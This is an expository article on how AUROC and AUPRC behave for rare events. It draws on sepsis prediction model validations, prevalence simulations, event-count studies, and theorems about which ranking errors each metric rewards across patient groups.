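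AUROC also varies between hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two systems where sepsis was most common, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two where it was rarest. An earlier analysis of nine hospitals, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also found that version 1 performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Both patterns are consistent with AUROC being invariant to prevalence. These hospitals have more sepsis because their patients are sicker, and sicker patients without sepsis are harder to distinguish from patients with it.

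### The prediction horizon

When a model scores patients repeatedly, evaluators choose a horizon, which is the time after a score within which the event must happen for that score to count as positive. A longer horizon raises prevalence because more scores count as positive. It also usually lowers AUROC, because the extra positives come from earlier in the patients' illness, when there is less to detect.

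Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the same scores over three horizons, keeping each system's alert threshold fixed.

| Horizon | AUROC across the four systems | Precision across the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.75 to 0.86 | 2% to 4% |
| 12 hours | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3% to 5% |
| Whole hospitalization | 0.72 to 0.83 | 13% to 26% |

A hospital would prefer the shortest horizon if it compared these rows by AUROC and the longest if it compared them by precision, even though the model and its alerts are the same in every row.

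Comparisons between studies can hide this effect. The meta-analysis *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pooled eight studies that predicted sepsis up to four hours ahead and 22 that predicted it further ahead. The average AUROC was slightly higher for the longer horizons (0.926 vs. 0.894). The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the studies define their prediction windows differently, so this is weak evidence that sepsis is easier to predict further ahead. Comparisons that keep the model and patients fixed are more informative.

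### Which scores count: the Epic Sepsis Model

Evaluations of the first Epic Sepsis Model show how much AUROC depends on which of a patient's scores are included. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalizations. The AUROC per hospitalization was 0.63, far below the value the developer had reported.

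At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Precision was 12%, so about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Precision was much lower for sepsis that developed within the next four hours. Clinicians who responded every time a score exceeded 6 would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one such case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

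Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic used a different definition but that its analysis wasn't wrong. Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much timing matters. It used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to one of three cut-off times.

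| Scores included for patients with sepsis | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC fell from 0.87 to slightly below chance, although the share of hospitalizations with sepsis did not change. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so once a doctor suspected sepsis and began treatment, the score could reflect that suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The AUROC of 0.87 therefore correctly measures how well scores from an entire stay separate patients who had sepsis at some point from those who did not, but this is of little use to a doctor.

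These results are about version 1. Epic released a redesigned version 2 in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found that it performed better than version 1 at all four of their health systems. By August 2025, 95 organizations were using version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1.

Even the rules for silencing alerts affect AUROC. In the hourly analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one lowered version 2's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis suppressed the alerts that would have come closer to onset.

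### Exclusion rules

When evaluators exclude patients or scores, even for good reasons, they rarely remove a random sample. Version 2 of the Epic model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. In Michigan, it lowered the prevalence from 5.9% to 4.1% by removing the cases with the earliest onset.

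An exclusion can also move AUROC and AUPRC in opposite directions. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. We would expect this if the restriction mainly removed patients whom no doctor suspected of having sepsis, because removing these easy patients would lower the AUROC and the resulting higher prevalence would raise the AUPRC. Cutting off predictions at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics instead lowered neither measure.

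### Outcome definitions

Changing the definition of the event changes which patients count as positive. Dutta and colleagues scored the same visits against three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |

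The patients without sepsis are almost the same in every row, since they account for at least 97% of visits under any definition. The differences in AUROC must come mostly from the patients with sepsis and from the onset time each definition assigns them. SEP-1 is the rarest outcome and has the highest AUROC, probably because it selects patients whose illness is easier to recognize. It also has a higher AUPRC than the Adult Sepsis Event despite its lower prevalence, so a difference in case mix can outweigh a difference in prevalence even for AUPRC.

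### Case-control sampling

Researchers sometimes keep every patient who had the event but only some of those who didn't, as controls. If they choose the controls at random, this is a pure prevalence shift, which raises AUPRC and does not change AUROC. If they choose them any other way, AUROC can change too.

If we pair the 100 patients who had the event in the earlier example with 100 controls, prevalence is 50% no matter where the controls come from.

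| Source of the 100 controls | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| The original 900 non-events | 0.75 | 0.785 |
| All 2,250 non-events, including the very healthy | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Only the 1,350 very healthy patients | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A study that compares septic patients with healthy volunteers resembles the case in the last row. Matching controls to cases by age or severity of illness has the opposite effect because it removes differences that make patients easier to rank.

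When a model scores patients repeatedly, researchers also have to choose a moment in each control's stay, because controls have no time of sepsis onset. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares two solutions, using a neural network trained on the American database MIMIC-IV. One follows controls until discharge, for at most seven days. The other gives each control an artificial onset time, copied from a randomly chosen patient with sepsis.

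Switching to artificial onsets lowered the AUROC by 0.14 for predictions made six hours before onset on the American data. Without artificial onsets, most controls were compared at a point a few hours before discharge, when they had largely recovered and were easy to recognize as low-risk. These hours affect the AUROC in the same way as the very healthy patients in the example.

The effect reversed when the researchers used the highest score of each stay. Artificial onsets raised the AUROC by 0.08 across 40,132 stays in Berlin intensive care units. Controls followed until discharge had more scores than septic patients followed only until onset, and a longer series is more likely to include a high score by chance. Tuttle and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Their patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so many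 controls had little time to trigger a false alert. Whether the choice of controls makes a model look better than it is therefore depends on how long each group contributes scores.

### A test across seven databases

One large experiment, however, appears to show that definitions of the population and the outcome hardly matter. Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025), in *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, built 475 logistic regression models from seven databases of insurance claims and medical records in the United States, Germany and Japan. The models predicted nine events over the following year, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis.

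For each event, the researchers varied three things:

- the database;
- the population, which was patients with a healthcare visit in 2017, patients with a flu vaccination in 2017, or everyone under observation on 1 January 2017;
- the outcome definition, such as any diagnosis code for the event or only a code from a hospital stay.

They then applied each model to every test set for the same event. They focused on the 237 models whose data contained at least 1,000 patients with the outcome, because estimates from fewer events are less stable.

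AUROC was generally stable when only the population or the outcome definition changed, but not when the database changed. AUPRC followed a similar pattern. Calibration was unstable after every kind of change, so a model could keep ranking patients well while its predicted risks became too high or too low.

These results are compatible with the sepsis studies because the experiment made a different comparison. For each test set, Reps and colleagues compared a model developed on matching data with models developed on other data, so both models in each comparison were tested on the same patients, at the same prevalence. A stable AUROC means that a model built for people with a flu vaccination ranks people with a healthcare visit about as well as a model built for people with a healthcare visit. It doesn't mean that either model has the same AUROC in both populations. The shared prevalence also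 explains how AUPRC could be stable even though a narrower outcome definition makes the event rarer.

The changes were also mild. The populations differed mainly in when follow-up began and shared some patients, and the researchers had developed all the outcome definitions carefully. They caution that a highly inaccurate definition might give different results. The experiment did not test a change as large as moving from intensive care to a whole hospital.

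### Two complaints about AUROC

People who distrust AUROC for rare events often combine the complaint that rarity inflates it with the complaint that a model with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alerts.

A change in prevalence alone does not inflate AUROC. Richardson and colleagues trace the popularity of the opposite claim to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who warned that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger. Their only support was the observation that a large change in the number of false positives may barely change the false positive rate. The warning then spread through textbooks, reviews and the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

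Rarity can seem to inflate AUROC because datasets in which an event is rare often include many people who were never at much risk. Those people raise AUROC because they are easy to rank. Adding the same number of people who are hard to rank would make the event just as rare but leave AUROC unchanged or lower it.

Precision at any point on the ROC curve depends on prevalence, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts. Of the four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the one with the highest AUROC, 0.92, had a precision of 20% at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. When they evaluated individual predictions over a four-hour horizon, its AUROC was still 0.86, but its precision was 2%. These AUROCs aren't inflated, because they measure how well the model ranks patients. A hospital that wants to know how many alerts will be false also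 needs the precision at its own threshold and prevalence.

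## Simulations that vary prevalence and hold the model fixed

A simulation can change only how common an event is, which is hard to do with real patients. Researchers draw scores for patients with the event from one distribution and scores for everyone else from another, vary how many of each they draw, and calculate AUROC and AUPRC. The results of four such simulations are consistent with one another and with the formula for precision, but three of the papers recommend AUPRC for rare events and the fourth defends AUROC.

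### Four simulations with the same result

Pinker's simulation is the simplest. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 30 for patients who will soon die, a mean of 20 for the others, and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Pinker generated 100 samples of 1,000 patients at each of six prevalences and averaged the results.

| Prevalence | 50% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
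|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.755 |
| AUPRC | 0.753 | 0.701 | 0.609 | 0.502 | 0.349 | 0.118 |

Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers. Non-events had a mean score of 0, and events had a mean of 0.5 for the worst classifier, 1 for the middle one and 1.5 for the best, all with a standard deviation of 1. The middle classifier is Pinker's model in different units. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, with one event for every 1, 9 or 99 non-events, and they simulated each combination of classifier and ratio 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed the same at all three ratios, but its AUPRC changed greatly. We can calculate the exact values from the score distributions.

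| Classifier | AUROC | AUPRC at 50% prevalence | AUPRC at 10% | AUPRC at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.638 | 0.626 | 0.164 | 0.018 |
| Middle | 0.760 | 0.753 | 0.293 | 0.042 |
| Best | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.478 | 0.115 |

The worst classifier has a higher AUPRC on balanced data than the best one has at 10% prevalence.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compared 1,000 events with either 1,000 or 10,000 non-events, also 1,000 times. It used five performance levels, two of which have the same AUROC but differently shaped ROC curves. The model with good early retrieval ranks many events at the top. Its false positive rate is F = R⁴, so it belongs to the same family as the earlier F = R³ and F = R⁷ models. The model with poor early retrieval has more false positives at the top but ranks few events near the bottom. The exact values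 for their distributions are as follows.

| Performance level | AUROC | AUPRC with 1,000 non-events | AUPRC with 10,000 non-events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Poor early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Good early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Excellent | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*The precision-recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch, 2015) simulated a diagnostic biomarker, varying the sizes of the diseased and healthy groups, the difference between their means and the spread of their values. At 50% prevalence, AUROC and AUPRC both had correlations above 0.95 with the biomarker's positive and negative predictive values. At 1% prevalence, some biomarkers had an AUROC above 0.9 but precision and AUPRC below 0.2. Precision had a correlation of 0.995 with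 AUPRC and 0.724 with AUROC.

If the scores of patients with and without the event follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model with an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUPRC of about 0.20 at 1% prevalence. The two values are therefore compatible, and this AUPRC is twenty times the chance baseline of 0.01.

### The case for AUPRC

People who respond to alerts care how many are true. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate this with the model that has poor early retrieval. At one point on its ROC curve, the model finds 500 of the 1,000 events. With 1,000 non-events, it also raises 160 false alerts, so precision is 76%. With 10,000 non-events, it raises 1,600 false alerts, and precision falls to 24%. The ROC plot shows the same point in both cases, so a reader who overlooks the number of non-events could easily think the model is equally useful in both.

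Pinker, who criticized the press coverage of an AUROC of 0.95, prefers AUPRC because it falls when events are rare and is therefore "less hype-able". Pinker doesn't regard low precision as a failure in itself. In a population where 2.3% of patients die within a day, a model that identifies some patients with a 40% chance of dying could be quite informative. Its value would also depend on how many of those patients clinicians would have missed, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures.

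The correlations that Ozenne and colleagues report support AUPRC less strongly than they seem to. AUPRC averages precision, so we would expect it to correlate closely with precision. The results show that AUROC is a poor guide to which of several biomarkers has the highest precision when a disease is rare, but not that AUPRCs from populations with different prevalences are comparable.

Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, because precision can be calculated from the curve and the prevalence. In one of their examples, the same point on the curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 with nine non-events per event and 0.39 with 99. They argue that supporters of AUPRC treat it as the true measure of performance and therefore see a constant AUROC as inflated when AUPRC falls. Their mathematics is correct, but readers can't calculate precision from an AUROC reported without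 its curve, and many who see the curve won't do the calculation.

### The case for AUROC and the partial AUROC

A hospital choosing between models tested elsewhere needs a metric that depends on the models and not on the test populations. AUROC ranks the three classifiers correctly regardless of the ratio of events to non-events in each test set, as long as the score distributions stay the same. AUPRC can rank them incorrectly, and Richardson and colleagues found that subtracting the chance baseline or dividing by it doesn't fix this.

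The best objection to AUROC is that two models can have the same AUROC even when the highest scores of one are much better at identifying events, a problem that has little to do with prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two early-retrieval models both have an AUROC of 0.80, but a hospital that can respond only to the highest scores would much prefer one of them. That model has a higher AUPRC even on balanced data.

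Richardson and colleagues simulated the same pair of models and agree that the full AUROC can't distinguish them. They recommend a partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false positive rate, such as 0.1. The McClish correction rescales this area so that random ranking still scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the model with good early retrieval, the unscaled area up to a false positive rate of 0.1 is 0.045. Random ranking would give 0.005 and perfect ranking 0.1, so the model achieves 42% of the possible improvement over chance, and its rescaled partial AUROC is 0.71. The model with poor early retrieval has a rescaled partial AUROC of 0.57. Neither value changes with prevalence.

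They also tried this on real data, with two methods for predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The newer method had an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.74, compared with 0.87 and 0.65 for a simple baseline. Resampling the data to a 1:1 ratio of binding to non-binding parts left AUROC unchanged, so class imbalance does not explain the small difference in AUROC. In the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 0.1, the newer method's advantage was 0.07. Its improvement was mostly among the highest scores, which matter most to someone deciding which parts of an antibody to modify.

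The partial AUROC requires choosing a maximum false positive rate, and the right choice depends on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a model that finds every event at a false positive rate of 0.1 has a precision of only 9%. A limit of 0.1 therefore includes many thresholds that a hospital with so few events would never use. Richardson and colleagues advise changing the limit only by factors of ten, barring a very good reason, so that results stay comparable. A limit of 0.01 would suit this hospital better, but the partial AUROC would then depend on far fewer false positives and be harder to estimate.

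Some supporters of AUPRC don't claim that it works across datasets. In *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019) recommend it for models that predict where species live, but warn that no single measure gives an absolute index for comparing datasets. Ventura and colleagues (2026) found in health data that AUROC stayed high while the balance between false positives and false negatives changed in clinically relevant ways. They conclude that AUROC alone is insufficient for imbalanced data. Their finding is a good reason to also report errors at a threshold, but it doesn't make AUPRC comparable between hospitals.

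### Event count or event rate

So far, rarity has meant low prevalence. Datasets also tend to contain few rare events, which makes every estimate less certain. Some criticism of AUROC may confuse these two problems.

Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, warn that AUROC can be misleading when outcomes are rare. In simulations and in a registry of heart valve replacements, they found models with a high AUROC but very low recall at the threshold that maximizes accuracy. But that threshold is a poor choice for rare events. Lowering it improves accuracy only if most of the newly flagged patients have the event, so the most accurate threshold may flag almost nobody even when the model ranks patients well.

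Minus and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, tested whether the number of events or the event rate makes AUROC unreliable. They used a plasmode simulation, which resamples real records instead of drawing scores from a formula. The mental health care records had 149 predictors for each person, and 0.92% of the records had the outcome, a suicide attempt.

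An earlier version of the study, Minus (2023), *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, describes the design in detail. Minus drew training sets of 5,000 to 1 million people from about 3.1 million, with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, and fitted logistic regression, ridge regression and random forest models to each set. Minus estimated each model's performance by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine-tenths of the data and tests on the rest. Minus then compared this estimate with the model's performance on 1 million other people. Combining the sizes, rates, methods and two ways of splitting the data gave 84 simulations, each with 500 or 1,000 repetitions.

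This design separates event count from event rate. A training set of 50,000 people at a rate of 0.92% contains about 460 events, and so does one of 100,000 people at 0.46%. If a low event rate by itself made AUROC estimates worse, the larger set should have produced worse ones. Minus found no systematic difference between such pairs in bias, squared error or how often confidence intervals contained the true value.

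With fewer than about 200 events, many of the cross-validated AUROCs were more than 0.1 away from the model's AUROC in the large test set. With more than about 1,000 events, the average error was close to zero for all three methods. The models themselves also performed worse when trained on few events. Logistic regression trained on the fewest events had an average AUROC below 0.6 in the large test set, compared with at least 0.8 at larger sizes. A low AUROC from a small study can therefore reflect a badly trained model as well as an imprecise estimate.

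The other measures behaved as their definitions suggest. The reliability of Minus's estimates depended on the number of events for recall and the number of non-events for specificity. Precision depended on the event rate even in large samples. If the 5% of people with the highest scores include half of all events, precision is 4.6% at an event rate of 0.46% and 18% at 1.84%, and collecting more data at either rate won't narrow the gap.

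Minus and colleagues conclude that AUROC is reliable for rare events if there are enough of them. Bias was near zero at 1,000 events in their data, but other predictors and methods may need more or fewer. To reach 1,000 events, a study of an event with a prevalence of 1% may need about 100,000 patients. The Boston sepsis study by Tuttle and colleagues just reaches 1,000 events when they are counted by hospitalization.

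### Why AUPRC is unstable with few events

Minus and colleagues didn't include AUPRC, but it also depends heavily on the number of events. With 20 events, average precision is the mean of 20 precision values, one for each event. The values for the highest-ranked events are based on only a few flagged patients, so they can change greatly by chance.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the event, and the patient ranked first is one of them. If that patient swaps places with the patient ranked second, who doesn't have the event, precision at the first event drops from 1 to 0.5. Average precision falls by 0.5/20, or 0.025. AUROC falls by 1/19,600, or about 0.00005, because one of the 19,600 pairs is now ranked in the wrong order. If there were 1,000 events among 50,000 patients, the same swap would lower average precision by 0.0005.

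Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, compared eight ways to estimate AUPRC on simulated data for which they knew the true value. One of their three pairs of distributions was the same as Pinker's. Most methods overestimated AUPRC when there were few events, and the number of events mattered more than the size of the dataset. They note that a dataset of 200 cases contains only 20 events at 10% prevalence.

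Pinker's results seem to include this bias. At 2.5% prevalence, with about 25 events per simulated sample, the average AUPRC was 0.118 (standard error 0.005), while the exact value for those distributions is 0.097. At 12.5% prevalence, with about 125 events per sample, the average was 0.349, close to the exact 0.342. The real effect of prevalence is therefore slightly larger than in Pinker's table.

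A shortage of non-events can cause a larger error. The bell-curve example from Baygin and colleagues, which had an AUPRC of 0.354 at 1% prevalence, used 100 scores from each group and 99 copies of each non-event. Its two distributions are the same as those of Richardson and colleagues' best classifier, whose exact AUPRC at that prevalence is 0.115. At the threshold that catches 20% of events, about 1% of non-events also exceed the threshold, so precision is 17%. A sample of 100 non-events may well contain none that score so high. Precision then appears to be 100%, and copying the non-events doesn't correct it. The 0.354 is therefore specific to that sample, and these bell curves lose more AUPRC at 1% prevalence than the F = R³ model, which has an AUPRC of 0.148.

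Brabec and colleagues also note that imbalanced data require larger test sets. They combine a confidence interval for recall with one for the false positive rate to get an interval for precision. If each has 95% confidence, the combined interval has about 90%. With a recall of 0.5, the standard error of recall alone is 22% of its value with 20 events and 7% with 200.

For AUPRC itself, Boyd, Eng and Page recommend a simple 95% interval:

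AUPRC ± 1.96 × √(AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC) / number of events)

An AUPRC of 0.30 has an interval of about 0.10 to 0.50 with 20 events, and 0.27 to 0.33 with 1,000. They also recommend a version on the logit scale, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Both versions contained the true value at least 95% of the time in their simulations. When events were few, intervals from cross-validation and from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, contained it less often than they should have. Cross-validation and the bootstrap use smaller or repeated samples, which worsens the overestimation.

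A measure with more random variation could still distinguish models better if it responds more strongly to real improvements. *Resolving power* tested this by converting the uncertainty of AUPRC to the AUROC scale. The simulation drew 10,000 cases from two bell curves at seven prevalences from 1% to 50%. For models with an AUROC of 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, AUPRC was less precise than AUROC at every prevalence, usually by about 10%, but by about 30% for the weakest model at the lowest prevalence. AUPRC was more precise only for models with an AUROC of 0.95 at prevalences of 20% or below.

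AUPRC's disadvantage was larger in a real example. Among 69,973 hospital records of patients with diabetes, 6,277 involved a readmission within 30 days, and a simple model had an AUROC of 0.646. The 95% interval for AUROC was 0.014 wide, while the interval for AUPRC on the same scale was 0.025 wide. The two results are consistent with AUROC being better for choosing among weak or moderately good models, even for someone who wants a high AUPRC. However, both depend on the assumption that models improve by raising the scores of all events equally. A change that mainly improves the top of the ranking would be easier to detect with AUPRC.

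### When the score distributions change as well

The four prevalence simulations keep the score distributions fixed by design. Minus and colleagues did something similar by drawing events and non-events at random from one set of records. Richardson and colleagues argue that this is the right way to isolate the effect of prevalence, and accept that AUROC can change when the distributions do.

They showed this with the antibody data. When they changed the ratio by sampling non-events at random, AUROC stayed the same and AUPRC changed. When they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring non-event, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same, as with the very healthy patients in the earlier example. Studies that map where a species lives can have the same problem if researchers extend the map to places where the species obviously couldn't live.

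A simulation by Cook and Ramadas instead varies how events are defined. Each case has a score and an underlying severity that are correlated, and only the most severe cases count as events. Making events rarer means setting a stricter cut-off for severity, so the remaining events are more extreme and easier to recognize. If the correlation is 0.5, AUROC rises from 0.73 when half the cases count as events to about 0.85 when only the top 1% do. This setup may be more realistic than a fixed distribution for outcomes that doctors define by a cut-off on a measure such as a laboratory value or a severity score. Richardson and colleagues, who discuss the simulation, interpret the higher AUROC as a real improvement in how well the classifier separates the groups, not a distortion caused by rarity.

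Which design is closer to reality depends on why prevalence differs between two hospitals, and a simulation can't show why. Published results can sometimes rule out a pure prevalence shift, because if a model beats chance at every threshold and its ROC curve stays the same, its AUPRC can't fall by a larger factor than prevalence does.

Saito and Rehmsmeier give an example that fails this test. They ran several tools for finding microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory RNAs, on two datasets. Prevalence was 6.9% in the first dataset and 0.8% in the second, lower by a factor of about 8. The AUPRC of one tool, RNAmicro, fell from 0.559 to 0.054, a factor of about 10, while its AUROC rose slightly from 0.858 to 0.886. The non-events in the first dataset were artificial sequences made by shuffling real genes, while those in the second were candidates from a worm's genome. The lower prevalence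 explains much of the fall in AUPRC, but RNAmicro must also have ranked the top candidates less well in the second dataset.

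## Which ranking errors each metric rewards when groups differ in prevalence

One hospital's data can also mix groups with very different event rates, such as older and younger patients. Even when a developer tests every model on the same patients, and so doesn't have to compare results across prevalences, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC can decide which model ranks first and which group of patients benefits. McDermott and colleagues prove two theorems about this choice. These build on their first theorem, which expressed both areas as averages over patients with the event.

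### The value of correcting one mistake

Here, a mistake is two patients next to each other in the ranking where the one without the event has the higher score. Correcting it means swapping their scores.

Suppose a model ranks eight patients, and those in second, fourth and seventh place have the event. This ranking contains three mistakes, and we can correct any one of them.

| Mistake corrected | AUROC | Average precision | Gain in average precision |
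|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.476 | |
| Ranks 1 and 2 | 0.600 | 0.643 | 0.167 |
| Ranks 3 and 4 | 0.600 | 0.532 | 0.056 |
| Ranks 6 and 7 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.024 |

Each correction puts one more of the 15 pairs in the right order, so AUROC always rises by 1/15. Average precision rises seven times as much for the top correction as for the bottom one. Theorem 2 generalizes this result. Correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more for mistakes at higher scores. *Efficient AUC Optimization for Information Ranking Applications* (2015) had already derived a broader version of the AUROC result. Swapping an event with a non-event that ranks d places above it raises AUROC by d divided by the number of event/non-event pairs, wherever the two are in the list.

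For average precision, the swap matters at only one event, the one that moves up. If it is the k-th event in the list and moves from rank r + 1 to rank r, precision there rises from k/(r + 1) to k/r. Average precision is the mean over all events, so

gain = k / (number of events × r × (r + 1))

The gain usually shrinks quickly further down the list. In the earlier example of 20 events among 1,000 patients, swapping the first two ranks changed average precision by 0.025. If the tenth event is at rank 101, moving it up one place adds about 1/500 as much.

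Under this formula, Theorem 2 has an exception. Its proof subtracts one from the false positives but not from the number of flagged patients, which also falls by one. If a list begins with five non-events, followed by an event, a non-event and an event, swapping the second event with the non-event just above it raises AUPRC slightly more than doing the same for the first event (0.018 against 0.017). The exception requires precision to rise steeply down the list, which rarely happens with a useful model.

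Theorem 2 does not depend on prevalence, since AUPRC gives extra weight to the top of the ranking even on balanced data. McDermott and colleagues conclude that an event's rarity is not in itself a reason to prefer AUPRC. The choice depends on whether errors among high scores matter more than other errors.

### Why AUPRC can favor the group with more events

Suppose the first four of the eight patients belong to a group in which half have the event, and the last four to a group in which a quarter do. Two of the mistakes are in the high-prevalence group and one is in the low-prevalence group. Correcting either mistake in the high-prevalence group raises average precision more than correcting the one in the low-prevalence group.

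Theorem 3 gives conditions under which this must happen. If the model is perfectly calibrated in the low-prevalence group and that group's prevalence approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable correction for AUPRC lies entirely within the other group approaches one. (The other group must contain a mistake to correct.)

The proof depends on how few high scores a calibrated model can give to a group with few events. On average, at least a fraction τ of the people scored above τ have events, so the share of the group above τ can't exceed its prevalence divided by τ. At 1% prevalence, at most 2% of the group can have a predicted risk above 50%. As prevalence falls further, the chance that anyone from this group scores high enough to be part of the top mistake approaches zero. By Theorem 2, the top mistake is the one most worth correcting.

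These corrections improve the ranking of patients within the high-prevalence group, but they don't help the model tell the two groups apart, a benefit that some papers attribute to AUPRC.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the difference in prevalence must be before the effect matters. It also keeps the number of patients fixed as prevalence falls, whereas a large dataset can contain many high-scoring patients even from a low-prevalence group. McDermott and colleagues name the assumption of perfect calibration as one of the theorem's largest limitations. If a model overestimates risk in the low-prevalence group, it could rank many of that group's patients near the top, and AUPRC would then reward corrections there. AUPRC favors corrections among high-scoring patients, so prevalence matters only to the extent that it determines which patients score highly.

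### Simulated groups at 5% and 1%

To test whether the effect appears at realistic prevalences, McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1% and a model with an AUROC of about 0.85. They improved the ranking step by step, guided by either overall AUROC or overall AUPRC, and tracked the AUROC within each group. They repeated this on 20 random datasets, using two procedures.

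The first procedure corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps, with 200 patients in each group. Under AUROC, it picked a mistake at random because every correction improves AUROC equally. Under AUPRC, it picked the mistake with the highest score. The second procedure ran for 25 steps with 100 patients in each group. At each step, it tried 15 random reshufflings that moved patients by at most three places, and kept the best. Like a change to a real model, a reshuffling can improve one part of the ranking and damage another.

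When AUROC guided the steps, both groups improved together. When AUPRC guided them, the 5% group improved much more than the 1% group, and in the second procedure the 1% group's AUROC fell.

The second procedure is the better evidence. The first assumes Theorem 2 by always choosing the highest-scoring mistake, so it can only illustrate the theory. But both use very small samples. At 1% prevalence, 200 patients include about two events and 100 patients include about one, so the AUROC of the low-prevalence group depends on where the one or two patients with events rank.

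### Four real datasets

McDermott and colleagues also trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race in each. Only one dataset, from intensive care, is clinical. Models trained on the other three predict whether someone earns over $50,000, reoffends within two years or passes the bar exam.

| Outcome and grouping | Higher event rate | Lower event rate | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
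|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.81 | 19.4 |
| Income, race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.02 | 12.4 |
| Death in intensive care, race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.49 | 4.6 |
| Reoffending, sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.32 | 12.6 |
| Reoffending, race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.31 | 13.1 |
| Bar exam, race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.25 | 19.3 |
| Death in intensive care, sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Bar exam, sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.01 | 1.0 |

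To get models that favored different groups, the researchers gave the higher-prevalence group ten different weights in training and tried 50 random settings for each weight. They measured each model's overall AUROC and AUPRC on validation data, then used test data to calculate its AUROC in the higher-prevalence group minus its AUROC in the other group. If choosing models by AUPRC favors the higher-prevalence group, this difference should have a stronger positive correlation with overall AUPRC than with overall AUROC.

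The results were mixed where the prevalence ratio between groups was small and went in the predicted direction where it was larger. McDermott and colleagues call the effect mild and suggest this may be because even the largest ratio was well below the five-to-one ratio in their simulations. Across the eight comparisons, AUPRC's extra tilt toward the higher-prevalence group had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the prevalence gap (p = 0.002).

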